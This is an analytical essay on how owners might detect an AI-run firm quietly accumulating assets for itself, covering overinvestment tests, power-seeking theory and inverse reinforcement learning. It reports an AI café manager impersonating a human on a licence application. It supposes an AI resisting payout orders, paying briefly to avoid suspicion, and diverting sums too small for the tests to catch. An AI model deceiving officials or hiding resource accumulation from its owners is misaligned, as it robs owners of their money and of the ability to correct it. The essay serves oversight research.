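# Detecting self-serving accumulation in AI-run firms that earn high returns

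## What self-serving accumulation by an AI-run firm would be

A firm engages in self-serving accumulation when it builds up assets and control for its own ends, or its manager's, instead of its owners'. Economists have studied the human version for decades. They mostly look for waste, because a manager who wants a bigger company than the owners need will eventually pay for growth that loses money. An AI running a firm might also pursue growth for its own sake but waste nothing, and a search for waste would then miss the accumulation.

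The example firm is a hypothetical company with $100m of capital and an AI in charge. It earns 20% a year, and its owners could expect 10% elsewhere at the same risk. The AI reinvests everything. If each new dollar earns the same return, the company has $120m after one year, $144m after two and about $619m after ten, while the owners have received nothing. Every year the AI recommends that they wait, and the advice is hard to fault, since a dollar left in the company earns twice what it would be expected to earn outside. The AI may be acting as a good steward would, building wealth that the owners will eventually collect, or it may be accumulating assets that it will never willingly hand over. The accounts could look the same in either case for all ten years.

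### The terms

An AI-run firm is a firm in which AI systems make most operating and investment decisions, whoever legally owns it. People may still do the physical work. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI systems in charge of real businesses, speaks of zero human "decision-makers", which, as Fortune (2026) explains, still allows for human employees. The definition here is looser, so a firm whose directors approve a few large purchases a year would still count.

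The owners are the people or bodies that the firm exists to serve and that hold the legal claim on its profits. An AI can run a firm without owning it. An AI agent named Luna manages Andon Market, Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. Sherwood News asked Luna whether an AI deserves compensation in *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, but Luna has no legal claim on any of the shop's takings. The shop is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns outright, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

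In finance, the cost of capital is the return that owners could expect elsewhere at the same risk, which is 10% for the example firm. Overinvestment means investing beyond the point at which a further dollar earns its cost of capital. The example firm earns 20% on every new dollar, so it is not overinvesting. If it put $1m into a warehouse that returned 6% a year, it would be overinvesting, and its owners would be $40,000 a year worse off than if they had invested the money elsewhere.

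More precisely, self-serving accumulation is building up assets and control for the firm's or its AI's own ends. Most importantly, this definition applies whether or not the investments earn high returns. The opposite is value creation, which means gains that owners can receive and that are made without merely taking value from customers, suppliers or rivals.

An AI has its "own ends", in the sense that matters to an owner, if its decisions consistently favour some outcome across varied circumstances, including those in which the owners want something else. This definition doesn't assume that the AI has a mind with wishes. A group of agents could also have such an end collectively. If each handles one part of a business, their combined decisions could favour the firm's survival and growth even though no single agent aims at it.

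### Why economists expect waste

The economist Michael Jensen gave the classic account of why managers hold on to cash that owners want in his 1986 paper, *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. Jensen defines free cash flow as the cash left over once a firm has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital. Managers would like to keep this cash because they gain from the firm's size. Their pay tends to rise with sales, a growing firm has more promotions to hand out, and controlling more resources gives them more power. Keeping the cash also lets them avoid the scrutiny that comes with raising money from investors the next time the firm needs it.

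So the managers keep the cash. By definition, the firm has already funded its good projects, so whatever the managers do with the leftover cash will earn less than the owners could have earned themselves. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which had large amounts of cash after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies kept exploring when exploration no longer covered its cost of capital, and they bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of electric motors.

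The argument that a manager's desire for size leads to waste assumes that the firm has run out of good investments. If it hasn't, a manager who wants size and an owner who wants profit will approve the same investments. Jensen thought the conflict was sharpest in firms with a lot of free cash flow, and the example firm has none in Jensen's sense. As long as it keeps finding projects that return 20%, it can spend every dollar well, and the theory gives no reason to expect waste.

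An AI's incentives give another reason to doubt that it would reveal self-serving accumulation through bad investments, as Jensen's oil executives did. The executives got much of what they wanted, in salary and standing, from the firm's current size, which even a bad acquisition increases immediately. An AI draws no salary, and if it has long-term goals, it needs resources later. The surest way to have more resources then is to invest well now, so a wasteful acquisition would set it back. This doesn't show that any AI has such goals, but it does mean that an owner can learn fairly little from good investment about whom it is meant to benefit.

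### Four cases

Returns and service can vary separately, which gives four kinds of firm.

| | Serves its owners | Serves itself |
|---|---|---|
| **High returns** | Good stewardship: the firm invests well and the owners can have the gains | Competent self-service: the firm invests well and the gains stay out of the owners' reach |
| **Low returns** | Honest failure: the firm tries to earn money for its owners and doesn't | Empire building: the firm grows at its owners' expense |

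Economists designed the conventional tests to catch empire building. The tests check, for instance, whether a buyer's share price falls when it announces an acquisition, or whether a dollar of new investment adds less than a dollar of market value. They measure waste, and the analyst then infers a motive from it. This inference can be wrong even for human managers, since an honest manager with poor judgement also wastes money. The problem is worse when self-serving accumulation is competent, because there is no waste from which to infer a motive. The example firm belongs in the top row of the table, but its returns don't determine which column it belongs in.

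Real firms will be harder to classify. A manager can serve the owners in most things and itself in a few, and a firm can also serve neither. For example, an AI that gives discounts to anyone who asks is serving its customers, if anyone. Cases like this matter for interpreting the trials so far.

### An AI that chases profit too hard

An AI may also take its owner's goal too far. Told to maximise profit, it might squeeze suppliers, mislead officials or break a rule that nobody thought to mention. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the AI manager, Mona, impersonated an Andon Labs employee in an application for an alcohol licence because it judged that officials would give a human priority, Observer reports. An owner should want to know about such misconduct, but the licence was for the café, and nothing suggests that Mona was accumulating anything for itself. Petersson has pointed to tests in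 which more ruthless models made more money, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), so owners who reward profit alone may well get more of this behaviour.

The two failures can lead to different behaviour when the owners change the instruction. Suppose the owners of the example firm tell the AI to pay out half of each year's earnings from now on. If the AI had merely taken "maximise profit" too literally, it would now have a different goal and would pay. If it was accumulating for itself, it would have a reason to resist. It might argue for one more year's delay, or tie the money up before the instruction takes effect. It might also pay for a while to avoid suspicion, so a single payment would be weak evidence of which failure had occurred.

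The boundary is not perfectly sharp. An AI rewarded in training for its final cash balance could keep accumulating cash even after the owners ask for something else. Although the tendency began as the owners' own goal, it would by then be self-serving accumulation, because the criterion is whether the owners can correct it, regardless of its origin.

### Where AI-run firms stand

No such firm exists yet. In most real trials so far, the AI has lost money, and the sums have been small.

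In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs on Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, agreed to stop when one of them questioned this, and was offering discounts again within days. The shop lost money. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) similarly says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular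 intervention by staff, and that they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

Observer reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs have since updated the system and added other agents, including an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, and that the vending business eventually became profitable and spread to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

Andon Market, a more ambitious trial, opened in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000 and an instruction to Luna to turn a profit. Luna orders the goods, sets the prices and plans the shifts. etailment reports that by mid-September a little over $60,000 remained, on revenue of about $20,000. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the AI. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes the shop as "down $62,000" a month earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the later balance unless $62,000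 was the amount left. The shop was losing money on either figure.

Luna is not responsible for all of that loss. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which is about half of the total running costs that Luna put at roughly $14,300 a month in May. Human staff can also step in. According to News Anyway, the lab prompted Luna to look up its own attendance policy before Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. So Andon Market is AI-run in its daily operations but only partly in its investments.

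The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), removes some of these complications. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Three of the strongest public models each devised and started five real businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments. The models could not send unsolicited sales messages, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to sell something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

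All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made only 12 sales. Andon Labs lists each business's result, and the losses total $2,742 on $15,000 of starting capital.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

The reported losses exclude the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger. Claude's funeral-programme business brought in $338, more than any other line Faisal mentions, but it also made the biggest loss of the 15, at $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending very little, because it had concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable course. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs thought this conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data. The test lasted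 only three days, in a holiday market, so it would be rash to conclude much from the ranking.

AI agents have earned large returns in simulation. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, a simulation that researchers at Princeton University released in June 2026. An agent runs a fictional subscription software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1m and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, but it cannot see customers' satisfaction or willingness to pay. The score is the cash left at the end, and the company goes bankrupt if its balance ever falls below zero.

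The researchers revised their results in July. Three of the 16 models finished the best of their three runs with more than the $1m they started with: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6m, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3m and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4m. Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in two, and a simple program with fixed rules and no language model made $15.8m. The first version of the results had credited Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8m, so the multiples should be treated as rough. Still, an AI turning $1m into more than $12m in one simulated run makes the example firm's 20% a year seem less far-fetched than the shop accounts do.

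None of these trials shows an AI accumulating for itself. When the agents failed their owners by being careless with money, it mostly went to other people, which is close to the opposite of hoarding. Claudius gave away stock, and Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop closed for lack of staff.

The absence of evidence should reassure an owner only a little, because the trials gave self-serving accumulation few chances to appear. A shop that is losing its budget has no surplus to withhold. CEO-Bench allows a surplus, but the agent's task is to accumulate cash and it cannot pay a dividend, so a model accumulating cash for its own ends and a model simply following instructions would both finish with as much as they could. Anthropic's account of Project Vend suggested that more intelligent and autonomous AIs may in the longer term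 have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. Project Vend could not test this, because Claudius could not reliably sell metal cubes at a profit.

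## Running the conventional overinvestment tests

An analyst who suspected the example firm of overinvesting would probably start with its acquisitions, since each has a date, a price and an immediate response from investors. The analyst would then look at the firm's total investment and compare it with what similar firms invest. Much of this requires a share price, so we will assume the example firm trades on a stock exchange. Nobody trades Andon Market's shares, so an analyst could not do the same for it.

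The example firm also needs a market value. At its 10% cost of capital, investors who expected to receive its $20m of earnings every year would pay $200m for it, because 10% of $200m is $20m. That price depends on their belief that the money will reach them, which we assume for now is correct.

### Share prices around an acquisition

The acquirer return is the change in a buyer's share price around the announcement of an acquisition, net of the market's movement. An analyst calculates it from daily prices for the buyer's shares, daily values of a market index and the announcement date. Economists call this method an event study.

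The analyst first works out how the share normally moves with the market, by fitting a line to its past daily returns:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is the share's usual percentage move when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020), in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, fitted the line to returns from 361 to 61 trading days before each announcement. The gap of about three months should keep most rumours of the deal out of the estimate. The analyst then subtracts the expected return from the actual return on each day around the announcement and adds up the differences, often over three days, from the day before to the day after.

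Suppose a share with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero rises 6.2% over those three days while the market rises 1%. The market accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the rise, so the acquirer return is 5%. A negative acquirer return suggests investors think the buyer is paying more than the business is worth to it.

Lang, Stulz and Walkling (1991), in *A test of the free cash flow hypothesis*, used acquirer returns to test Jensen's theory that spare cash leads to bad investments. They sorted bidders by Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by what its assets would cost to replace. A high q is a sign of good investment opportunities, since investors value the firm's assets at more than their cost. Among bidders with a low q, those with more cash flow had significantly worse returns. The economists found no such relation among bidders with a high q, and both results fit Jensen's theory.

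An analyst should add up the dollar gains and losses from a firm's acquisitions as well as average the percentage returns, because the average alone could hide one ruinous deal among many small good ones. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, added up the changes in buyers' market values around acquisitions from 1998 to 2001. The buyers' shareholders lost $240bn, or 12 cents for every dollar spent, compared with 1.6 cents in the 1980s. Yet the average acquirer return was positive, at 0.69%, because the losses were concentrated in a few huge deals. Of the 4,136 acquisitions, 87 lost more than $1bn each and $397bn in total, while the other 4,049 together gained $157bn.

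Suppose the example firm pays $50m for a business that would be worth $60m under its management. If investors agree with that valuation and did not expect the deal, the firm's market value rises from $200m to $210m. The acquirer return is 5%, so the firm passes.

A good steward and an AI accumulating for itself would both make this purchase. Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu reach a similar result for human managers in *The Determinants of Merger Waves*. In their model, managers who seek growth and managers who want to enrich shareholders both make every merger that raises the firm's Tobin's q. The only difference is that growth-seekers also accept some mergers that lower it.

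A good record might not last, either. The firms that made the 87 worst acquisitions had announced others in the years just before that investors, on average, welcomed. Moeller and colleagues consider their evidence consistent with a later idea of Jensen's, that a high share price gives managers the freedom to make poor acquisitions once they have run out of good ones. The owners of the example firm could see a long series of positive acquirer returns only because the firm hasn't yet run out of good acquisitions.

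### Marginal q

Marginal q covers all of a firm's investment, not just its acquisitions. It is the market value that new investment adds, divided by the cost of that investment. *Marginal q, Tobin's q, Cash Flow and Investment* (Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu, 2004) derives it from the present value of the cash that the investment will generate.

Suppose a firm invests an amount I in year t and earns a constant return r on it for ever. If the firm's cost of capital is i, the present value of the investment is

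PVₜ = (r / i) × Iₜ

An investment of $100m that earns 12% a year for ever, in a firm with a 10% cost of capital, has a present value of $120m. The ratio of the return to the cost of capital, r / i, is called marginal q, or qₘ, and is 1.2 here. Few real projects earn the same return every year, so r is the constant return that would give the same present value as the project's actual returns.

Nobody can observe r directly, so the economists infer it from market value. Let M be the total value of the firm's shares and debt at the end of a year. Then

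Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + PVₜ − δMₜ₋₁ + μₜ

This year's market value is last year's, plus the value of the new investment, minus the depreciation of the existing assets at a rate δ, plus μ, the error that investors make in valuing the firm. If those errors average out to zero, the analyst can drop μ, replace PVₜ with qₘIₜ and rearrange:

qₘ = [Mₜ − (1 − δ)Mₜ₋₁] / Iₜ

The numerator is the firm's market value minus what its old assets would be worth by themselves, and the denominator is what the firm invested. The threshold is one, because below that a dollar of investment has added less than a dollar of value. The analyst doesn't have to estimate the cost of capital separately, because investors discount a risky firm's profits more heavily, so the firm must earn a higher return to add the same market value.

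Gugler and his co-authors define investment broadly, as after-tax profits plus depreciation, minus dividends, plus money raised from new debt and shares. They also add spending on research and advertising, which can create valuable know-how and brands. They estimate a depreciation rate for each industry and adjust for shocks that affect a whole industry in one year. Volatile share prices make single-year results erratic, so they classify each firm by its average over the whole period, weighting each year by the amount invested.

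They applied this to 560 US firms with data from 1977 to 1996. Marginal q was at or above one for 167 firms and below one for 393, so by this measure about 70% overinvested. The firms with marginal q below one were on average about twice as large as the others and grew less than a third as fast. This group also included four times as many oil companies, which fits Jensen's account of that industry. Only 60 of the 560 firms had a marginal q within 0.1 of one.

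Assuming no depreciation, the example firm starts the year worth $200m, earns $20m and reinvests all of it at a 20% return. The new investment brings in $4m a year, which is worth $40m at a 10% cost of capital, so the firm ends the year worth $240m. Marginal q is (240 − 200) / 20 = 2, which is also the return divided by the cost of capital (0.20 / 0.10). This is well above the threshold of 1, so the firm passes.

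The firm would pass by a smaller margin if investors had anticipated the investment, because part of the gain would already have been in the share price. Gugler and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their estimates towards one. If investors had known about the $20m investment and its return a year ahead, they would have valued the firm at about $218m at the start of the year.

| | Investors are surprised | Investors know a year ahead |
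|---|---|---|
| Market value at start of year | $200m | $218m |
| Market value at end of year | $240m | $240m |
| Investment | $20m | $20m |
| Measured marginal q | 2.0 | 1.09 |

Marginal q also depends on the assumed depreciation rate. In the case where investors are surprised, each percentage point adds $2m to the numerator and so 0.1 to marginal q. An error of a few points could change the verdict on a firm whose marginal q is near 1, though it would make little difference to one at 2.

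Gugler and his co-authors class firms with a ratio above one as possibly short of cash, so a ratio of 2 is not the neutral result an owner might expect. They reason that a firm with enough money would keep investing until its next project earned only its cost of capital, so a firm that stops earlier may have been unable to raise more money. They allow for other explanations, such as managers who are too cautious. They also expect firms that are short of cash to pay little or nothing in dividends.

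The example firm has a marginal q of 2 and has paid its owners nothing in ten years, so it fits this description. The paper concludes that the best investment policies would direct funds to firms that are short of cash and take funds from firms whose managers overinvest. Owners who followed this advice would give the example firm more money. They would see the missing dividends, which might otherwise have made them suspicious, as further evidence that the firm needed it.

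Even in the original sample, low dividends and high returns were only loosely related. The median firm above one paid out about 20% of its cash flow as dividends, the same as the median firm below one. Gugler and his co-authors infer that the firms above one cannot all have been short of cash in every year. A cash shortage is therefore a guess about why returns are high, and an owner should check it by asking whether the firm has tried and failed to raise money.

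### Richardson's residual

In 2006 the accounting researcher Scott Richardson proposed predicting a firm's investment from its growth prospects and other characteristics, and treating any investment above the prediction as overinvestment. *A balancing act* (Guariglia and Yang, 2016) sets out the steps and applies them to Chinese listed firms.

The analyst calculates a firm's new investment for the year by subtracting depreciation and amortisation, which estimate the spending needed to maintain existing assets, from total investment. The analyst then runs a regression across many firms to predict new investment from each firm's Tobin's q, cash, size, age, profitability, debt and new investment the year before, controlling for year and industry. The residual is actual new investment minus the prediction, so it is positive when a firm invested more than predicted.

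The next step is to test whether excess investment rises with free cash flow, defined here as the cash from operations left after maintenance and the predicted new investment. The average firm in Richardson's sample invested 13.1% of its assets each year, including 5.7 points for maintenance. Overinvestment was concentrated in the firms with the highest free cash flow. Guariglia and Yang found a similar pattern in China between 1998 and 2014. Among firms that invested more than predicted, the excess rose more strongly with free cash flow in those that had cash to spare.

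Richardson saw this as evidence that managers were spending money that they should have returned to shareholders. Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of "Overinvestment of free cash flow"*, accepted that firms' investment depended too much on their current cash flow, but found Richardson's evidence about the cause "not convincing". A firm that can't borrow easily will also invest more when it has more cash, even if its managers are loyal to the shareholders. A positive residual therefore shows unusual investment, but the analyst still has to find out why it happened.

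Richardson's residual could flag the example firm even though marginal q does not. The firm puts $20m, or 20% of its assets, into new investment (ignoring maintenance). If the regression predicts 12% for a firm with its prospects, the residual is 8% of assets, or $8m. Free cash flow is also $8m, which is the $20m the firm earned minus the $12m of predicted investment, and the firm has invested all of it. Richardson associated this pattern with self-interested managers. The calculation leaves out the 20% a year that the $8m earns.

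The flag might weaken over time, however, because a firm's investment in one year raises the prediction for the next. If the regression gives last year's investment a weight of 0.5, an unexpected rise from 12% to 20% in one year will raise the following year's prediction to 16%, and the residual will halve even though the firm is still investing 20%. Guariglia and Yang's equation also contains a term for each firm's usual level of investment. If the analyst includes that term in the prediction, a firm that has always reinvested heavily will have a residual close to zero. An AI that had accumulated steadily from the beginning would therefore be harder to catch than one that had recently started.

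The definition of investment can also change the result. Richardson counts acquisitions, so the example firm's $50m purchase would produce a large positive residual in the year it was made, even though it added $10m of value. Guariglia and Yang exclude acquisitions, so the purchase would not appear in their measure.

The choice of comparison firms might matter even more. A regression of this kind makes the average residual zero, so if most firms in the sample overinvest, overinvesting will look normal. No group of profitable AI-run firms exists for comparison, so an analyst would have to use firms run by people, whose investment depends partly on how much their managers can oversee. An AI might face a different limit, so it could invest more than those firms do without being self-serving.

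### Faults in the measurements

The acquirer return is the easiest of these measures to calculate and probably the least reliable. In a version of their paper revised in 2024, Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen collected 47,543 acquisition announcements by listed US buyers between 1980 and 2018 and compared acquirer returns with later outcomes where they had the data.

One outcome was whether the buyer wrote off a substantial part of the deal's goodwill within five years. Goodwill is the part of the price above the fair value of the target's identifiable assets, so writing it off usually means the buyer paid too much or failed to get the benefits it expected. The other outcomes were the buyer's return on assets, compared with its industry and its own earlier performance, and whether the deal went ahead. Acquirer returns, measured over three or eleven days, had correlations of −0.010 to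 0.015 with these outcomes and explained at most 0.2% of the variation in any of them.

Ben-David and colleagues could predict the outcomes reasonably well from facts that were public at the announcement, such as the size of the deal relative to the buyer and whether the buyer paid in cash or shares. The outcomes also correlated with one another, which suggests that they measure something about the quality of a deal.

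In a summary of the published version of *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, Ben-David (2026) explains what may be going wrong. An acquisition also gives investors news about the buyer, for instance that its own research has failed or that it has changed its strategy. Since the buyer is usually much larger than the target, a small change in investors' opinion of the buyer can move its share price more than their opinion of the deal does. Microsoft's shares rose 2.25% when it bought CyberX for $160m, which added about $33.5bn to its market value, far more than the purchase itself could plausibly have created. In about 27% of the deals with positive returns, the implied gain was larger than the purchase price.

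The same problem affects the losses that Moeller and colleagues reported. The 87 worst deals they studied lost an average of $2.31 for every dollar spent, which is more than a buyer would normally lose even if the target turned out to be worthless. They concluded that investors had probably reassessed the buyers as well. Those buyers later performed poorly, so the falls in their share prices contained information, but much of it may have been about the firms in general rather than the deals.

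The example firm's gain from the purchase is 5% of its market value. Three-day acquirer returns in Ben-David and colleagues' data have a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so other news could easily hide a gain of that size or turn it into an apparent loss. The signal would also weaken as the firm grew. After ten years the firm would have about $619m of capital and, by the same reasoning as before, a market value of about $1.2bn, so a $10m gain would be only 0.8% of its value.

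Ben-David recommends that boards judge acquisitions by later outcomes, such as operating performance. An owner of an AI-run firm could do this even if the firm had no share price, by recording what each purchase was supposed to earn and comparing that with what it earned. Managers have some discretion over when to write off goodwill, so someone other than the AI should make that decision.

Tobin's q has a different fault, which is that a firm can raise it by investing too little. Dybvig and Warachka, in *Tobin's q Does Not Measure Firm Performance*, give the example of a firm that has invested $10 and is worth $15, so its Tobin's q is 1.5. Investing another $20 would increase its market value by $24 and make its shareholders $4 better off, but would lower its Tobin's q to 39 / 30 = 1.3. A manager whose pay depended on the ratio would turn the project down. This fault matters less for Lang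 and colleagues' study, because they used Tobin's q to measure a firm's opportunities instead of its performance.

Dybvig and Warachka add in a footnote that the same criticism would apply to marginal q. If returns diminish as a firm expands, its owners gain most when it invests until another dollar earns exactly its cost of capital, at which point marginal q is 1. A marginal q of 2 is therefore no better than 1.1, and might mean that the firm has turned down projects that would have earned 12% or 15%. An AI that knew its owners were watching marginal q could keep it high by making only its best investments.

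A firm can also earn a good overall return while funding bad projects. Suppose the example firm put $4m of its $20m into something that earned nothing, and the other $16m earned 25%. The $20m would still earn $4m a year, and marginal q would still be 2. To find the $4m that earned nothing, a director would need the return on each project.

Even so, passing the marginal q test is useful evidence if the result holds for many years. Investors' mistakes in single years matter less over a long period, and a firm that kept funding poor projects, as Jensen's oil companies did, would find it hard to keep its marginal q well above one. A low rate of goodwill write-offs would support the result, but a run of positive acquirer returns would add very little. The owners of the example firm could then reasonably conclude that it wasn't wasting money on a large scale, which would rule out both empire building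 and honest failure.

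## What a passed test does and does not show

The owners of the example firm now have good reason to think that it isn't wasting their money. But the more often a self-serving firm would pass the test too, the less this result should lower their suspicion that the firm is accumulating for itself. The likelihood ratio compares the two possibilities by dividing the probability of a piece of evidence if the firm serves itself by its probability if the firm serves its owners. A ratio far below one should reassure the owners, a ratio far above one should alarm them, and a ratio near one should hardly change their minds.

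The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 5% chance that the firm serves itself means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that firms serving their owners pass the conventional tests 90% of the time, human empire builders 30% of the time, and competent self-serving AIs 85% of the time.

| | Human manager | AI manager |
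|---|---|---|
| Suspicion before the test | 5% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 | 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94 |
| Suspicion after a pass | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 0.70 / 0.10 = 7 | 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5 |
| Suspicion after a fail | 27% | 7.3% |

Passing the test reduces suspicion of the human manager by about two-thirds but barely reduces suspicion of the AI. Failing it isn't very informative about the AI either. Of 1,000 AI-run firms, 50 would be self-serving, and 7 or 8 of those would fail. Another 95 failures would come from the 950 firms that serve their owners, so most of the firms that fail would be honest.

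Repeating the test helps only a little. Even if each year's result were independent of the last, the AI would have to pass about 19 times to lower suspicion of it as much as a single pass lowers suspicion of the human. An AI that invests well this year will probably invest well next year whatever its aims, so the results won't be independent and later passes will add even less.

The owners may also be unsure which kind of self-serving AI they might have. Say the 5% splits evenly between AIs that waste money as human empire builders do and competent ones that don't. A pass then cuts the chance of a wasteful one from 2.5% to 0.8%, but the chance of a competent one only from 2.5% to 2.4%. So the tests still do what economists designed them to do, but most of the remaining suspicion is of competent self-serving AIs, which the tests can't detect.

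### Why different aims lead to the same investments

The 85% in the example depends on self-serving behaviour no longer leading to waste, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent that moves through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome. At any point the agent can bring about a range of "lotteries", which are sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Suppose that position X offers every lottery that position Y does, and also lets the agent adjust each one slightly in any direction. The agent can then improve on its favourite lottery in Y by choosing X and moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will therefore choose X, whatever its goals are, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

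Money is one of Tarsney's examples of a resource that could widen an agent's range in this way. With $120m, the example firm's AI can do roughly everything it could have done with $100m, and do it somewhat better. It would therefore prefer a project returning 20% to a warehouse returning 6% whether it wanted to make its owners rich, run the firm forever or cover Nevada in trees. Tarsney adds that such an agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position, so a willingness to take sensible risks wouldn't distinguish these goals either.

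Tarsney concedes that treating money as useful for any end requires a lot of idealisation. Most real choices also involve trade-offs, where each option opens up some possibilities and closes off others, so the options can't be ranked by how much power they give. If a laboratory and a shipping fleet would each return 20%, different aims might favour different purchases. The owners could learn something about the AI's aims from its choice, but the conventional tests would score both purchases the same.

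Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a resource can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it at any cost. Thorstad could use more money, but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI could find its owners' money useful and still hand it over. This is a good reason to start with low suspicion, but it doesn't improve the test. The test is weak because a self-serving AI would also invest at 20%, and it wouldn't have to do anything comparable to robbing a bank to do so. Thorstad also points out that the formal results on power-seeking are equally compatible with an agent that wants power to benefit humanity. In a firm, this agent would be the good steward, and it would want the 20% project too.

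An AI with its own ends must at some point spend money on them, but the amount could be too small to detect. If the AI diverted 1% of what its investments earned, the firm's return would fall from 20% to 19.8% and its marginal q from 2 to 1.98. An error of a fifth of a percentage point in the assumed depreciation rate would have the same effect. Even if such diversions were large enough to cut the pass rate of self-serving AIs to 70%, the probability that an AI that passed was self-serving would still be 3.9%.

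The AI could also delay any financial loss for as long as it is accumulating. If it ran out of good projects, as Jensen's oil executives did, it could buy a portfolio of shares that returned 10%, the firm's cost of capital. Marginal q on that investment would be 1 (0.10 / 0.10), so the AI would have wasted nothing except fees and taxes, but the owners still wouldn't have their money. Investors might mark down the firm's shares if they began to doubt it would ever pay out, but they would need evidence other than its returns.

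### What behaviour leaves open about goals

Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of the owners' problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. They observe an agent's behaviour and try to infer its reward function, a rule that scores each thing the agent might do or bring about. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is the best possible. The set always has more than one member. For instance, it includes the function that scores everything at zero, because all behaviour does equally well under that function.

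A more worrying pair of goals for the owners of the example firm would be:

The steward is meant to maximize the money the owners hold at the end of year ten, while the hoarder is meant to maximize the money the firm holds at that point.

At the end of each year, the AI decides how much to pay out. A dollar paid to the owners at the end of year nine would grow to $1.10 by the end of year ten, but if the firm kept it, it could pay them $1.20 then. The steward therefore keeps the dollar, and the same reasoning applies in every earlier year. The hoarder never has a reason to pay. The two make the same first nine decisions, so everything the owners see before the tenth has a likelihood ratio of exactly one and can't help them tell the two apart. At the end of year ten, the steward pays out $619m and the hoarder pays nothing.

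Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes one can make to a reward function without changing the data that an observer would see. One of them, which researchers have known about since the 1990s, is called potential shaping. Let Φ(s) be any score for the state s that the firm is in, and let γ be the weight the agent puts on next year's reward relative to this year's. Then replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

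R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each year's bonus for reaching a state cancels the next year's penalty for leaving it, so the extra terms add up to a constant over the firm's life and don't change the best decisions. An AI could "enjoy" the firm's growth every year in this sense and still pay out everything on the same day a steward would, so the owners don't need to tell the two apart.

An owner might go further and argue, with some reason, that the AI's goals don't matter at all while returns are high. If the owners took out their $100m at the start and earned 10% a year elsewhere, they would have about $259m after ten years. If they leave it in and there is a 4.7% chance that the AI keeps everything, they would have about $590m on average. If they are indifferent to risk, they should leave it in unless they think the chance of losing it all is above about 58%.

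But on the same figures, the expected loss from a hoarder is about $29m, so even an owner who is happy to stay invested should pay a fair amount for a way to find out earlier. Skalse and colleagues also show why good behaviour so far gives no guarantee. Ambiguity about the goal is harmless only if every goal that fits the data leads to the same outcome, and a change in the environment can make those outcomes differ. They prove that, for a broad class of data, a reward function can be altered so that it fits all the old behaviour equally well but gives any scores whatsoever to actions whose consequences have since changed. The proof concerns small mathematical worlds and assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads, but the comparison with the firm is fairly close. For nine years the firm could keep the money by investing it, and nobody objected. Once the owners ask for the money,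 the firm can keep it only by refusing them, and the nine years of records contain no instance of that choice.

### Looking where the predictions differ

The owners should therefore look for situations in which a steward and a self-serving AI would behave differently. Some will arise on their own. If new projects returned only 8% from year six, a steward would start paying out, since the owners could earn 10% elsewhere, while a self-serving AI would keep the money. The owners could also create such a situation, for example by asking for money earlier than planned.

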